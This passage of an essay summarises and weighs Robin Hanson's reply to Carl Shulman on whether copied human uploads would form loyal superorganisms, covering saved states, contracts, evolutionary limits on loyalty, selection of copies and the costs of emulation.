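### Hanson's reply

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agrees that shared values make it easier to work together, but doubts that they help enough to be worthwhile. He observes that in nature and in business, loyalty and common values are strong within small units such as a team and much weaker across a nation. He expects uploads to be similar, with groups perhaps somewhat larger than today's but nothing close to a single group that runs the world.

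Returning a copy to an old saved state slows innovation, because the copy loses what it learned on the job. Shulman's groups could still improve by saving a new state from a well-trained copy. But if copies have adapted to different jobs, there may be no way to combine what they have learned in one mind, and a copy that is fairly good at everything may be worse at each job than a specialist. Each new saved state could also include changed values, so someone would have to test it again. Hanson also points out that evolution has been shaping people into loyal team members for a very long time. Making them even more loyal would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

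Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits that Shulman attributes to self-sacrifice. Before being copied, an upload could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Hanson compares this to farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough. But he does expect large numbers of workers in the same trade to be copies of one highly trained upload, which would make it a little easier for them to cooperate.

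Neither writer has data, since nobody has run an economy of copied people. Hanson's objections to a single superorganism taking over everything are strong, because Shulman doesn't weigh the cost of keeping everyone's values the same while copies specialise in different jobs. His objections to selection itself are weaker, because he accepts that his contracts would favour people who peacefully agree to such terms, though he thinks less strongly than a superorganism would. In the table, the successful line only had to accept terms that the others refused, and needed no loyalty to its copies.

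High costs would delay all of this. At the memo's estimate of $40,000 an hour, few employers would want a second copy of anyone, and they might fill the jobs with cheaper AI first. Shulman advises selecting, testing and bringing up the first uploads with great care before competition sets in. That would help only if someone also controlled which of them got copied. In the example, even if a careful committee had chosen 99 of the first 100 uploads well, copies of the one bad choice would have made up almost the whole population within two years.
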